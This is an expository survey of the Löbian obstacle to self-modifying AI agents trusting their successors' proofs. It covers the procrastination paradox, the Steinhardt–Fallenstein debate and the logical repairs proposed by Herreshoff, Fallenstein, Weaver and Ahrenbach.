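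Christiano presented this argument informally because he found a formal version very hard to work with. He concluded that A may still improve itself, but that for any substantial improvement it needs a different reason from the one that persuades us.

Suppose A has 100 hours and can check a billion pairs in the 50 hours it allows for searching. A successor with a checker twice as fast could check the same billion pairs in 25 hours and spend 75 hours on the task. Christiano accepts that A can approve this successor if A can prove that more time on the task always helps. The successor examines only proofs that A would have examined anyway. If the successor instead uses all 50 hours to check two billion pairs, the obstacle returns, because A has to trust proofs from the second billion that it would not have examined itself.

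Fallenstein and Soares draw the same conclusion about Gödel machines, Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A Gödel machine can't use the general argument to justify turning into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. They suggest it could accept only successors with weaker theories, but consider this undesirable.

They also find a difficulty in how the machine reasons about its present code. Its target theorem states that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run that code, so the machine has to reason about what the code would do. Because the machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, it can't rule out that its searcher might one day find a contradiction, use it to prove a target theorem for some arbitrary program, and happen to pick the best program there is. The machine therefore can't prove that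 any particular rewrite is better than continuing to run its present code.

This second conclusion seems too broad when the agent loses something by waiting. If its searcher can't finish anything useful before the shops close, Schmidhuber's agent with the empty fridge can prove that leaving now is better than waiting, whatever the searcher might prove later. Without such a deadline, the agent needs some other limit on what it could gain by continuing to search, and it can't get one by assuming that its searcher will prove only true statements.

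### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent more confidence in its own proofs can also go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an example. Their agent's goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Its fallback is to press. Pressing is worth 1, and doing nothing is worth as much as the agent's choice at the next step.

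Suppose the agent may use the soundness schema for its own system. It can then prove that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing:

- At the next step, the agent will either press the button or do nothing.
- If it presses, the button gets pressed, so doing nothing now is just as good as pressing now.
- If it does nothing, it must have a proof that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. By the schema, what it has proved is true.

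The checker accepts this proof and the agent does nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

At each step the agent relies on a later step to press the button, so the button is never pressed. If there were a last step, the agent would have to press the button then, and it could rightly rely on that at every earlier step. The problem would also disappear if delay reduced the value of pressing. If that value fell by a tenth with each step, waiting would yield at most 90% of the value of pressing now, so the agent would press at once. The paradox therefore requires an endless future and a goal that loses no value through delay, and no real machine is likely to meet both conditions exactly.

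Even so, the paradox is a useful test for attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle. The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, regardless of the details of the logic. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of it exposed problems in two proposals, including one that replaced proofs with probabilities.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, presses the button as its fallback action. ZFC doesn't contain its own soundness schema, so the agent can't use this argument to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The restriction that stops the agent from approving some good successors also stops it from leaving the work to a successor that will never do it.

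### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, thought that this research began from the wrong problem. He and Fallenstein debated it in the comments on Muehlhauser's forum post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no procedure can do this for every program. He asked why existing methods of program analysis would not be enough if such limits were going to matter for a human-level AI.

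Fallenstein replied that the second observation did not address the worry about self-modifying AI. Everyone who understands the halting problem, Fallenstein argued, knows that we can still analyse useful classes of programs. The worry came from applying Löb's theorem directly to an agent that tries to justify a successor by trusting its proofs.

Steinhardt then made a concrete proposal for a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates a utility. To improve the program, we replace the function that chooses actions, and we want to prove that after some finite time the new version always achieves higher utility than the old one would have. Proving this for an arbitrary new function may be impossible, but the AI designs the function itself, so it can pick one that is easy to analyse.

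One of the methods he suggested is to divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new function might cause. The list may include moves that never happen, as long as it includes every move that can. Suppose a function controls the water in a tank, and we group the levels into low, medium, high and overflowing. The function opens the inlet only when the level is low, and in one step the water can rise by at most one group. From low, the tank can stay low or become medium. From medium, it can't rise, because the inlet is closed. A program can follow these possible moves to prove that a tank that starts low never overflows, without calculating any exact water level.

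Steinhardt suggested that if this was too restrictive, the AI could require a safety proof for every proposed change. It would miss changes that are safe but not provably safe, which he didn't regard as a serious loss. He agreed that an AI can't justify a change just by observing that its new version will act only on proofs. He thought this showed that the proof has to be substantive, and that researchers should turn to better methods instead of trying to fix a naive one.

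### Fallenstein's reply about long chains

According to Fallenstein, MIRI's work had started with requiring a proof for every change. She asked why Steinhardt thought his own proposal was safe. Presumably he reasoned that the AI accepts a change only with a proof of safety, so any change it accepts is safe. She considered this reasoning good, but the AI itself can't carry it out in T. This obstacle has nothing to do with safe programs that lack proofs.

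The AI needs that reasoning because it has to look so far ahead. Fallenstein imagined a series of AIs, from AI₁ to AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, each of which designs the next. The builders of AI₁ cannot analyse the code of AI₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, because a far more intelligent system will design it on principles that no one yet understands. They can only argue that each AI builds safe successors because its own builder made sure of that. AI₁ cannot foresee the details much better than they can, so it needs the same kind of argument when it builds AI₂.

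She contrasted this with ordinary program analysis, in which an engineer can prove that a loop ends because a counter goes down by one on each pass and the loop stops at zero. It is much less clear how to extend that method to a program that creates a second program, which creates a third that goes out into the world and uses whatever transistors it finds there. In that case, she argued, the first program has to establish that the second will reason correctly about the third.

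Another participant in the thread asked Steinhardt whether a program analyser can handle its own code. Steinhardt answered that it can, and that it treats its own code like any other. It might report that its own code never uses memory before reserving it. It may also return "unsure", and an AI that gets this result for one change can try a different change. The participant objected that such an analyser never has to establish that its own reports are true. This seems right, because an analyser can prove many facts about its own code without proving that its proofs are trustworthy, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to the latter.

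### How much certainty each step needs

Fallenstein's case also depends on the claim that long chains of rewrites need something like proof. In the interview with Muehlhauser, she considered an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. Over a billion rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion per step keeps the total risk within 1%, while at one in a million per step we would expect a thousand failures. Steinhardt had suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to bound the total risk over long periods even when every step involves some chance. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks in certain circumstances, but thought most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

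Fallenstein also did not think that experiments could provide it. One participant in the thread recommended GOLEM, a design by Ben Goertzel in which an AI tries out its successors in simulation. Her interview suggests why this might not be enough. An early rewrite may have to work as intended after the AI has become far more capable and spread through the solar system, and the AI can't simulate that before it has those resources. Formal proof was the only way she knew to be extremely confident about situations so different from any the AI can test.

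Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gives a related reason for preferring proofs. With statistical tests, each self-modification carries a separate chance of disaster, and those chances accumulate. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step because they all depend on the same axioms, so if the axioms are true, a billion proofs are as reliable as one. This argument covers only what the proofs establish. Hardware faults can still accumulate, and a false axiom could make every proof in the chain unreliable at once.

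Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. She expected the emulation either to fail or to think hard about how sure it needed to be and then refuse most of the changes. She thought it would have to use formally verified proofs to be sure enough. She conceded that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but argued that it doesn't give enough confidence.

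Steinhardt remained unconvinced. He said that the arguments began to look "really fishy" when he thought about concrete instances. He argued that good practice called for a concrete example of the obstacle, which MIRI had not produced, and that everything he knew from AI and verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein answered that she could describe toy models in which the obstacle appears, but not a realistic self-improving AI that runs into it, because nobody could write down a realistic self-improving AI. She asked whether he expected that some more human-like form of reasoning would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough, and he said that this was essentially his view. He left the technical points for a conversation with Christiano, so the question remained open in the thread.

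Yudkowsky concedes that the theory is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but compares it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is a long way from a practical chess program, but he argues that people who couldn't give it would be confused about the rules or about what a chess program has to do. A commenter replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of advanced AI, so work on any one of them would probably be wasted.

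The chess analogy supports studying the obstacle, but it doesn't show that real systems will face it. A chess program has to play chess, whereas a self-improving AI doesn't have to justify its changes by formal proof. Coding agents that judge their changes by tests, for example, never face the obstacle. Steinhardt's request for a realistic example was fair, and toy models only partly satisfy it.

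### Which successors a direct analysis can cover

The toy models are still enough to test Steinhardt's suggestion that an agent can choose successors that are easy to analyse. In the register example, the parent can easily build such a successor, one that adds and multiplies its two numbers and writes them only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove from the code that this successor never makes a wrong entry. The successor can find the numbers with proofs, guesses or a neural network, because its safety does not depend on how it found them. This works whenever a finite calculation can confirm that an action is acceptable before the successor takes it.

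Direct analysis also covers changes that leave behaviour the same. One commenter in the thread imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI then gains the ability to edit its own code. Fallenstein predicted that the system would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because the module wasn't designed for self-modification. The commenter asked whether the module would really reject switching to a faster sorting method.

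The parent can approve some changes to its successor without proving that either system is safe in absolute terms. For example, if the successor differs only in its sorting program, the parent's theory T can prove that the old and new programs return the same list for every input. The successor is then as safe as the parent, provided the timing makes no difference to safety. The parent can approve a faster proof checker in the same way, as long as the successor uses it on the same proofs as before. Such changes improve speed, and the gains could become large over time, but they don't let a successor accept anything that the parent would not have accepted.

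A third method can cover an endless chain of successors. Suppose a fixed outer layer of software keeps a network port closed, and no program running inside it can alter the layer or open the port. T can prove by induction that the port stays closed however many times the programs inside replace one another. The parent doesn't have to know how they reason or whether their proofs are correct. So Fallenstein's claim that long chains require trust in the successors' reasoning is too strong for this kind of requirement. But the method works only if the layer stays in place and people can specify the harm as an event the layer can block. It doesn't cover her example of a program that moves on to transistors it finds elsewhere.

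Steinhardt's methods do not cover successors that must judge new designs by proof alone, with no calculation to confirm the result and no outer layer to contain it. The methods therefore suit agents that improve within limits their designers have set, but Fallenstein's difficulty applies to agents that may redesign everything, including the safeguards.

Even then, the parent can analyse the successor's rule for accepting proofs. *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post, considers programs that are asked either whether they would like some chocolate or whether they accept a given program as their successor. The designers want every program in any chain of successors to accept the chocolate. Suppose we call a program good if this holds for every chain that starts with it. A program that accepts a successor only if T proves that successor good can't prove itself good. It would have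 to prove that T never proves that a program that refuses chocolate is good, and that again amounts to proving that T is consistent.

The post then changes what the program has to prove. A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good in the same sense. Under this definition, the program can approve a copy of itself, because the copy accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only when T proves that the successor is good. The parent only inspects the copy's rule for accepting proofs, as in the first line of the argument in Fallenstein and Soares, and never has to infer that a statement is true because it has been proved. If T is sound, a good program's successor is good because T proves that it is, and the same applies to each later successor, so every program in the chain accepts the chocolate. The designers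 rely on the soundness of T for this conclusion, but the agent doesn't have to prove that T is sound.

The post describes this solution as brittle. For example, the parent program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof of goodness exists. The method also fails for goals that an agent may postpone. Say a program is good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves good. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good if and only if T proves that it is good. T can prove this equivalence, so the statement that the program is good has the same form as Henkin's sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement, and the parent installs a successor that will never press the button.

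## Logical systems built to trust their successors

Most attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle change the formal system T rather than the definition of a good program, which determines what the parent has to prove. Löb's theorem stops a consistent theory from proving its own soundness schema, but not from proving another theory's. A parent could therefore reason in one theory and build a successor that acts on proofs in a different one. The hard part is continuing this for many generations without giving any agent a theory that proves falsehoods.

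### A ladder of theories

Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement. T₀ is ZFC, and T₁ adds the soundness schema for T₀, which contains the sentence "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₆, because "if T₆ proves φ, then φ" is an axiom of T₇. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and the chain continues down to T₀.

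To show that every level is consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number. The sets below such a cardinal form a miniature universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. Everything ZFC proves is true in that universe, so the axioms of T₁ hold there too. Everything T₁ proves is therefore true there, and the same argument works at each higher level.

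After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can't use the argument again. It can still make changes it can analyse directly, such as switching to a faster sorting program. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfying, but designers can set the limit on rewrites very high. A short program can list the axioms of level one trillion, so designers who expect a billion rewrites can start at that level. They must choose the starting level in advance, though, and each successor can prove less than its parent could.

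The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers, and T_ω contains the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T_ω has the soundness schema for each Tₙ, so it can wait until it builds its successor and then pick n as large as it likes. The theory T_{ω+1} adds the soundness schema for T_ω, and later theories continue the pattern.

The chains are still finite, because each rewrite moves to a smaller ordinal and every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. An agent at ω + 2 could pass through ω + 1 and ω, but the successor after that must use a theory indexed by a whole number. If that number is ten, at most ten more rewrites can follow.

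A different choice of theories would not remove this limit if agents need to trust each other about a wide enough range of claims. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) study theories that can describe both whole numbers and sets of them. One theory ranks above another if it proves that the other is right about every claim of a certain form, roughly "for every set of numbers, such-and-such holds". They prove that no sequence of theories descends forever in this ranking if the theories are right about such claims and contain a modest set of basic axioms. Each such theory therefore has an ordinal rank, even if nobody built it as part of a ladder. For somewhat stronger theories, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

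### Why the simplest endless sequence fails

Suppose we number the theories in the other direction, so that there is no last one. Let each Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on forever.

Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasts descending sequences like this one with ascending ladders, which we can build step by step from a theory we already accept. Descending sequences have no such starting point, and Visser says they "rest on presumption".

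The definition also looks circular, because the axioms of each theory refer to the next. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits it. A commenter similarly thought that several versions of "good" might fit the definition in *Working through a small tiling result*, but then realised that, by Löb's theorem, they are all provably equivalent.

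So the endless sequence exists, but every theory in it is inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and let PA be Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose D is true, and let Tₙ be a consistent theory in the sequence.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ proves D.
3. Tₙ also contains PA. So everything that PA + D proves, Tₙ proves too, and PA + D is consistent.
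4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so PA + D proves its own consistency.
5. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is inconsistent, which means that PA proves D false.

Since PA is sound, D is false and no theory in the sequence is consistent.

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved the general result, according to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025). If a program can list a sequence of theories that extend PA, and PA can prove that each one proves the next consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent. They also showed that there are endless sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. For those sequences, PA can confirm this for each theory separately, but it can't prove that it holds for all of them.

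### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to use this gap, which appears in the 2013 paper that he wrote with Yudkowsky. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Herreshoff's Tₙ consists of PA and, for every φ, this axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular n, PA can check the condition by calculation. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so every Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But to prove that the condition holds for all n, PA would have to prove that ZF is consistent, and it can't. Step 2 of the argument against the simple sequence therefore fails in PA. Łełyk and Walsh describe a 1988 sequence of Visser's with the same properties, and their version of his proof uses a condition almost identical to Herreshoff's.

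The sequence is consistent if ZF is. To prove this, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ is then false, so Tₙ proves no more than PA does. The theory before it amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and T₀ amounts to the theory reached from PA after n such steps. ZF can prove that every theory built this way is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

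Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZF can prove this by calculation, and it then proves its own consistency, so ZF is inconsistent too. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is T₀. The later theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

These theories are not sound, however, because all of them prove that ZF is inconsistent. If we add the sentence "ZF is consistent" to each of them, PA can show that every enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. The argument about D then applies, so all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. A theory that becomes inconsistent when a sentence is added proves that sentence false, so each original theory proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, even though it can confirm for each particular number that the number does not code one.

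This false belief can affect what an agent does. For example, T₀ proves that a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, and presses a button when it finds one, will eventually press the button. An agent whose only goal is to have the button pressed could install this machine and turn to other things, but if ZF is consistent, the machine would never press it. This is the procrastination paradox again, with the machine in place of the agent's future self.

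An agent that only has to avoid certain events is in less danger, because T₀ is consistent and therefore cannot prove a false sentence of the form "for every input and every number of steps, this program performs no forbidden action".

### One theory with an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. She adds a constant κ to the language of PA. It stands for a whole number, but no axiom determines which one. The theory, T_κ, has an axiom for each formula φ:

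If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent takes an action only if T_κ proves that everything will stay safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent wants to install a copy of itself, and can show that the handover takes one step and is safe. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the copy will act only on a proof that everything will stay safe for κ steps after it takes over. The parent can infer from the existence of that proof that everything will stay safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the handover step gives the κ safe steps that the parent needed to prove.

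Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the parent infers something slightly weaker than what the copy has proved. When φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives "if T_κ proves φ, then φ", but only if κ > 0, which T_κ can't prove.

We can show by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 4, then every theorem φ(κ) is true when κ is 4, and this makes the new axioms true when κ is 5. Anything proved in T_κ is therefore true for every value of κ. If the agent proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps, so the designers can conclude that it is safe forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion in T_κ, because it depends on T_κ being sound for every value of κ.

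The agent also can't use T_κ to justify endless delay. If its goal is to have the button pressed within κ steps, the proof must still work when κ is 0, so the agent has to press it at once. But designers must express every goal in terms of κ steps. They can write "nothing leaks for the next κ steps" this way, but not "the user eventually gets a reply".

### Sound theories that never run out

In December 2013, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a sequence that she and Christiano had constructed by weakening Herreshoff's axioms. Each Tₙ now consists of PA and a single extra axiom:

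If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

These theories are consistent by the same argument as Herreshoff's, with ZFC in place of ZF, but they are also sound. The extra axiom of Tₙ amounts at most to the claim that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true, so Tₙ has only true axioms. The argument showing that Herreshoff's theories prove ZF inconsistent doesn't apply here, because it requires each theory to infer that a contradiction exists from the next theory's proof that one does. The next theory's consistency alone doesn't justify that inference.

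As shown earlier, consistency does justify trust in claims that a property holds at every time t, as long as a program can check the property at each t. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore rely on any such claim that its successor proves in Tₙ₊₁. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which qualifies if a program could in principle work out whether the world still exists at any given time.

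The machine described earlier writes two numbers into its registers only if it has a proof that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A parent that reasons in the same theory as this machine can't approve it as a successor, but a parent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁. For example, T₁ disproves the claim that 3 and 3 are correct, and T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ proves that the successor will never find a proof of that claim. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on without end.

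Nobody needs to be certain that ZFC is consistent to use this sequence. If N were the first number to encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, T_N would prove no more than PA, and T₀ would be the Nth level of an ordinary ladder. T₀'s axioms would still be true, but the chain of trust would end after N rewrites. N would have to be enormous, given how long mathematicians have used ZFC without finding a contradiction. Fallenstein also mentions a version that replaces ZFC in the condition with T₀ itself, which is consistent as long as PA, PA + Con(PA) and the higher levels of this ladder are.

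Each theory in the sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ doesn't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein showed that the loss is limited. The theories' proof-theoretic ordinals never increase, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. She conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but had not checked this.

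Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare expected utilities. The utility at each future step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. Action a yields 0.4 at every step and the fallback b yields 0.5. After four steps, the weighted total is 0.375 for a and about 0.469 for b, and the weights of all later steps add up to 0.0625. Even if a yielded the maximum from then on, its total would be only 0.4375, which is less than b's total after four steps, so a finite calculation shows that a is worse.

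If a is at least as good as b, no such calculation will ever show that a is worse, however many steps it covers. The comparison is therefore a claim about every number of steps, and an agent in Tₙ can rely on its successor's proof of it. This approach requires designers to accept discounting, and a program must be able to compute the utility of each step. Without discounting, the agent needed only a definition of expected utility.

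### How much more an endless chain could trust

Some important guarantees don't have the form "for every time t". "Every request eventually gets a reply" means that for every request, a reply arrives at some later time. If the reply hasn't come yet, no finite calculation shows that it never will.

Łełyk and Walsh describe which guarantees an endless chain can support. A theory is *1-consistent* if it proves no false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable property holds". This form covers the claim about replies. A theory is *2-consistent* if it also proves no false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z a checkable property holds", which includes claims such as "after some point, the controller never fails again".

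Pakhomov and Walsh settled both cases in their earlier work. A program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 1-consistent, but no program can do this for 2-consistency. So a designer can't have an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next, as in Herreshoff's sequence.

The result for 1-consistency is encouraging because it covers the goal that led to the procrastination paradox. If a 1-consistent theory proves that the button will be pressed at some time, then it will be, although an agent that relies on the theory might postpone the task for an extremely long time.

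Łełyk and Walsh also study infinite sequences of theories too complicated for any program to list, and find that in some of them each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. Whether such sequences exist depends on how complicated they are allowed to be and on how the theories describe them. An agent would have little use for one, because it could not in general compute which theory to give its successor.

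### Reflective coherence

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an agent to be able to generalise from what it knows it can prove. Suppose T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)". It seems reasonable for the agent to conclude "for every n, A(n)". A theory T is *reflectively coherent* if it proves the second sentence whenever it proves the first.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver proves that no consistent theory of the relevant kind is reflectively coherent. Let T be a theory of this kind, and let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". As explained earlier, T proves that it can prove A(n) for every n. If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, so T would be inconsistent.

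A program q that misbehaves if it finds a proof in T of its own safety shows the practical danger of reflective coherence. T proves that for every n it can prove q harmless for the first n steps. If T were reflectively coherent, it would therefore prove that q is always harmless, and q would find that proof and misbehave.

Yet the 2013 paper claims to have achieved reflectively coherent belief. The two results are compatible only if we distinguish one theory from a sequence of theories. In Herreshoff's sequence, T₀ can infer "A(n) for every n" from "for every n, T₁ proves A(n)", because it has the soundness schema for T₁. T₀ can't, in general, make the same inference about its own proofs. So Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction lets an agent generalise from what its successor can prove, but Weaver's proof rules out the original aim, which was for the agent to generalise from what it can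 prove itself.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own proposal adds a new predicate to the language. Write J(φ) for "φ is *assertible*", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. J is not defined as provability in any particular system. Its axioms include these:

- If φ, then J(φ). Weaver calls this *capture*.
- If J(φ → ψ) and J(φ), then J(ψ).
- J(A(n)) holds for every n if and only if J("A(n) for every n").

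Weaver omits the axiom "if J(φ), then φ" because, he argues, it would endorse all justifications at once, including those that use the axiom itself. He also omits the law of excluded middle, the rule that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences that contain J.

These restrictions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If we assume L, then L is not assertible, but capture implies that it is. So we can prove ¬L. With the missing axiom, we could also prove that L is not assertible, because if it were, it would be true, which contradicts ¬L. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction.

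To get a system that endorses itself, Weaver starts from a theory that extends PA and adds the axioms for J, along with the statement that all of these axioms are assertible. By capture, this last statement is assertible too. Modus ponens preserves assertibility, so the system can prove by induction on the length of proofs that everything it proves is assertible. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible.

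This is a single statement about all of the system's theorems, and it doesn't violate Löb's theorem. But it is much weaker than it sounds, because all the axioms for J remain true if we interpret J so that every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. The system therefore can't prove that J distinguishes good justifications from bad ones. If the underlying theory is consistent but unsound, the enlarged system may even prove that a false sentence is assertible. For example, if the underlying theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged system proves J(0 = 1).

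The assurance comes from a theorem that Weaver proves from outside the system. If the underlying theory is sound, then for any false sentence of arithmetic φ, the enlarged system never proves φ, J(φ), J(J(φ)) or any longer version. He can therefore add a rule that if the agent may take an action on the basis of φ, it may also take it on the basis of J(φ).

His earlier suggestion was to let "φ is provable" license whatever φ licenses. This rule handles the cases that suggestion could not. If the agent proves "φ, or φ is provable", it can derive J(φ) in either case. For example, it can approve a version of q that searches for proofs in the enlarged system. If the underlying theory is sound, the enlarged system proves J("q is safe") but never "q is safe", so q never finds the proof that would make it misbehave. If the agent proves that every instance A(n) is provable, it can derive that each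 instance is assertible, and then that the general claim is assertible. It still can't assert the general claim, but it may act as if it had proved the claim.

The rule works for an assistant that only proves theorems, and Weaver suggests restricting successors to this role where possible. For successors that act, he uses an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent acts only if it proves that J applies κ₁ times to the sentence "the goal is achieved". The second needs κ₂ applications, which is one fewer. If the second agent has such a proof, the first can prove that the result is assertible, which supplies the missing application of J.

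No ordinary whole numbers can satisfy all these conditions, because whole numbers can't decrease forever. The axioms about the constants are still consistent, because any finite number of them can be satisfied together if κ₁ is large enough. Weaver thinks that Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's constructions have a similar "nonstandard flavor", and he doubts that an ordinary solution exists. Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories resolves this doubt for goals about every moment in time, but not for goals in general.

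Weaver's chain doesn't solve the procrastination paradox either. His derivation uses only the facts that the successor will act and that it will act only with a licence. Suppose every agent can either activate the next agent or, if it finds no licence to do anything else, press the button. Each can then prove that its successor will act with a licence, so each may activate the next. If they all do, they all have a licence and none of them presses the button.

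### Beliefs that escape Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) starts from logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. If □φ is read as "the agent believes φ", condition (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem becomes *positive introspection*, which means that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. The standard logics of belief assume this, and also that the agent never believes a contradiction.

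Ahrenbach shows that these assumptions conflict if the agent can form beliefs about self-referential sentences. Since the agent never believes a contradiction, the sentence "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem, and the agent believes all theorems. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes that 0 = 1.

His solution is to replace positive introspection, for both knowledge and belief, with the weaker requirement that an agent believes φ only if it doesn't also believe that it fails to know φ. He then gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails. In situation w, the agent thinks it is in situation v. In v, p is false and the agent correctly thinks it is in v, so it doesn't believe p there. This makes "if I believe p, then p" true in v, so the agent in w believes that sentence, but it doesn't believe p, because p is false in v.

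Giving up positive introspection doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T, because condition (c) is a fact about provability in T that designers can't remove by choosing a different logic of belief. Giving it up may be reasonable for people, who are often unsure what they believe.

Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge also has a problem that doesn't involve positive introspection. He keeps the principles that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Let X be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know X". If the agent knew X, X would be true, and so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know X, which is equivalent to X itself. X is therefore a theorem, so the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This is a form of the knower paradox. It doesn't appear in Ahrenbach's models because they cover only sentences without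 self-reference, although he introduces the logic for agents that can use self-referential sentences. The argument doesn't apply to belief alone, since beliefs can be false, but a parent can't approve a successor based on beliefs that may be false.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite ladder | Full trust in a successor one level down | Level 7 allows seven rewrites, and each successor is weaker |
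| Ladder through the ordinals | Full trust, with the number of rewrites chosen later | Every chain is still finite |
| Herreshoff's sequence | Full trust in an endless chain of successors | Every theory falsely proves ZF inconsistent, which permits endless procrastination |
| Parametric polymorphism | Endless rewrites within one theory, each with safety for κ steps | Designers must express every goal in terms of κ steps |
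| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Endless trust in claims about every time t | No trust in claims that something will eventually happen |
| Weaver's assertibility predicate | Action on the news that a proof exists | The agent can't infer φ from J(φ), and successors that act can procrastinate forever |
| Ahrenbach's belief logics | Consistent beliefs without Löb's theorem | No positive introspection, so belief can't be provability in T, and knowledge still leads to a paradox |

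## Acceptance with bounded proofs, outside checkers or probabilities

Every logical repair so far lets a successor act on proofs of any length, but a real machine can read only proofs that fit in its memory. Suppose the designers allow the successor only proofs of at most N symbols, and write □_Nφ for "some text of at most N symbols is a proof of φ in T". The parent can then replace □φ → φ with the weaker sentence □_Nφ → φ. T proves this sentence for every φ and N, whether or not it proves φ, by the same two cases as for a single text. Either some text of at most N symbols proves φ, or T proves, by going through all such texts one by one, that none does.

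A length limit therefore removes the Löbian obstacle in principle, but the parent or its proposer still has to write out the argument.

### What a length limit costs

Checking texts one by one is as hopeless here as it was in the brute-force search for a proof.

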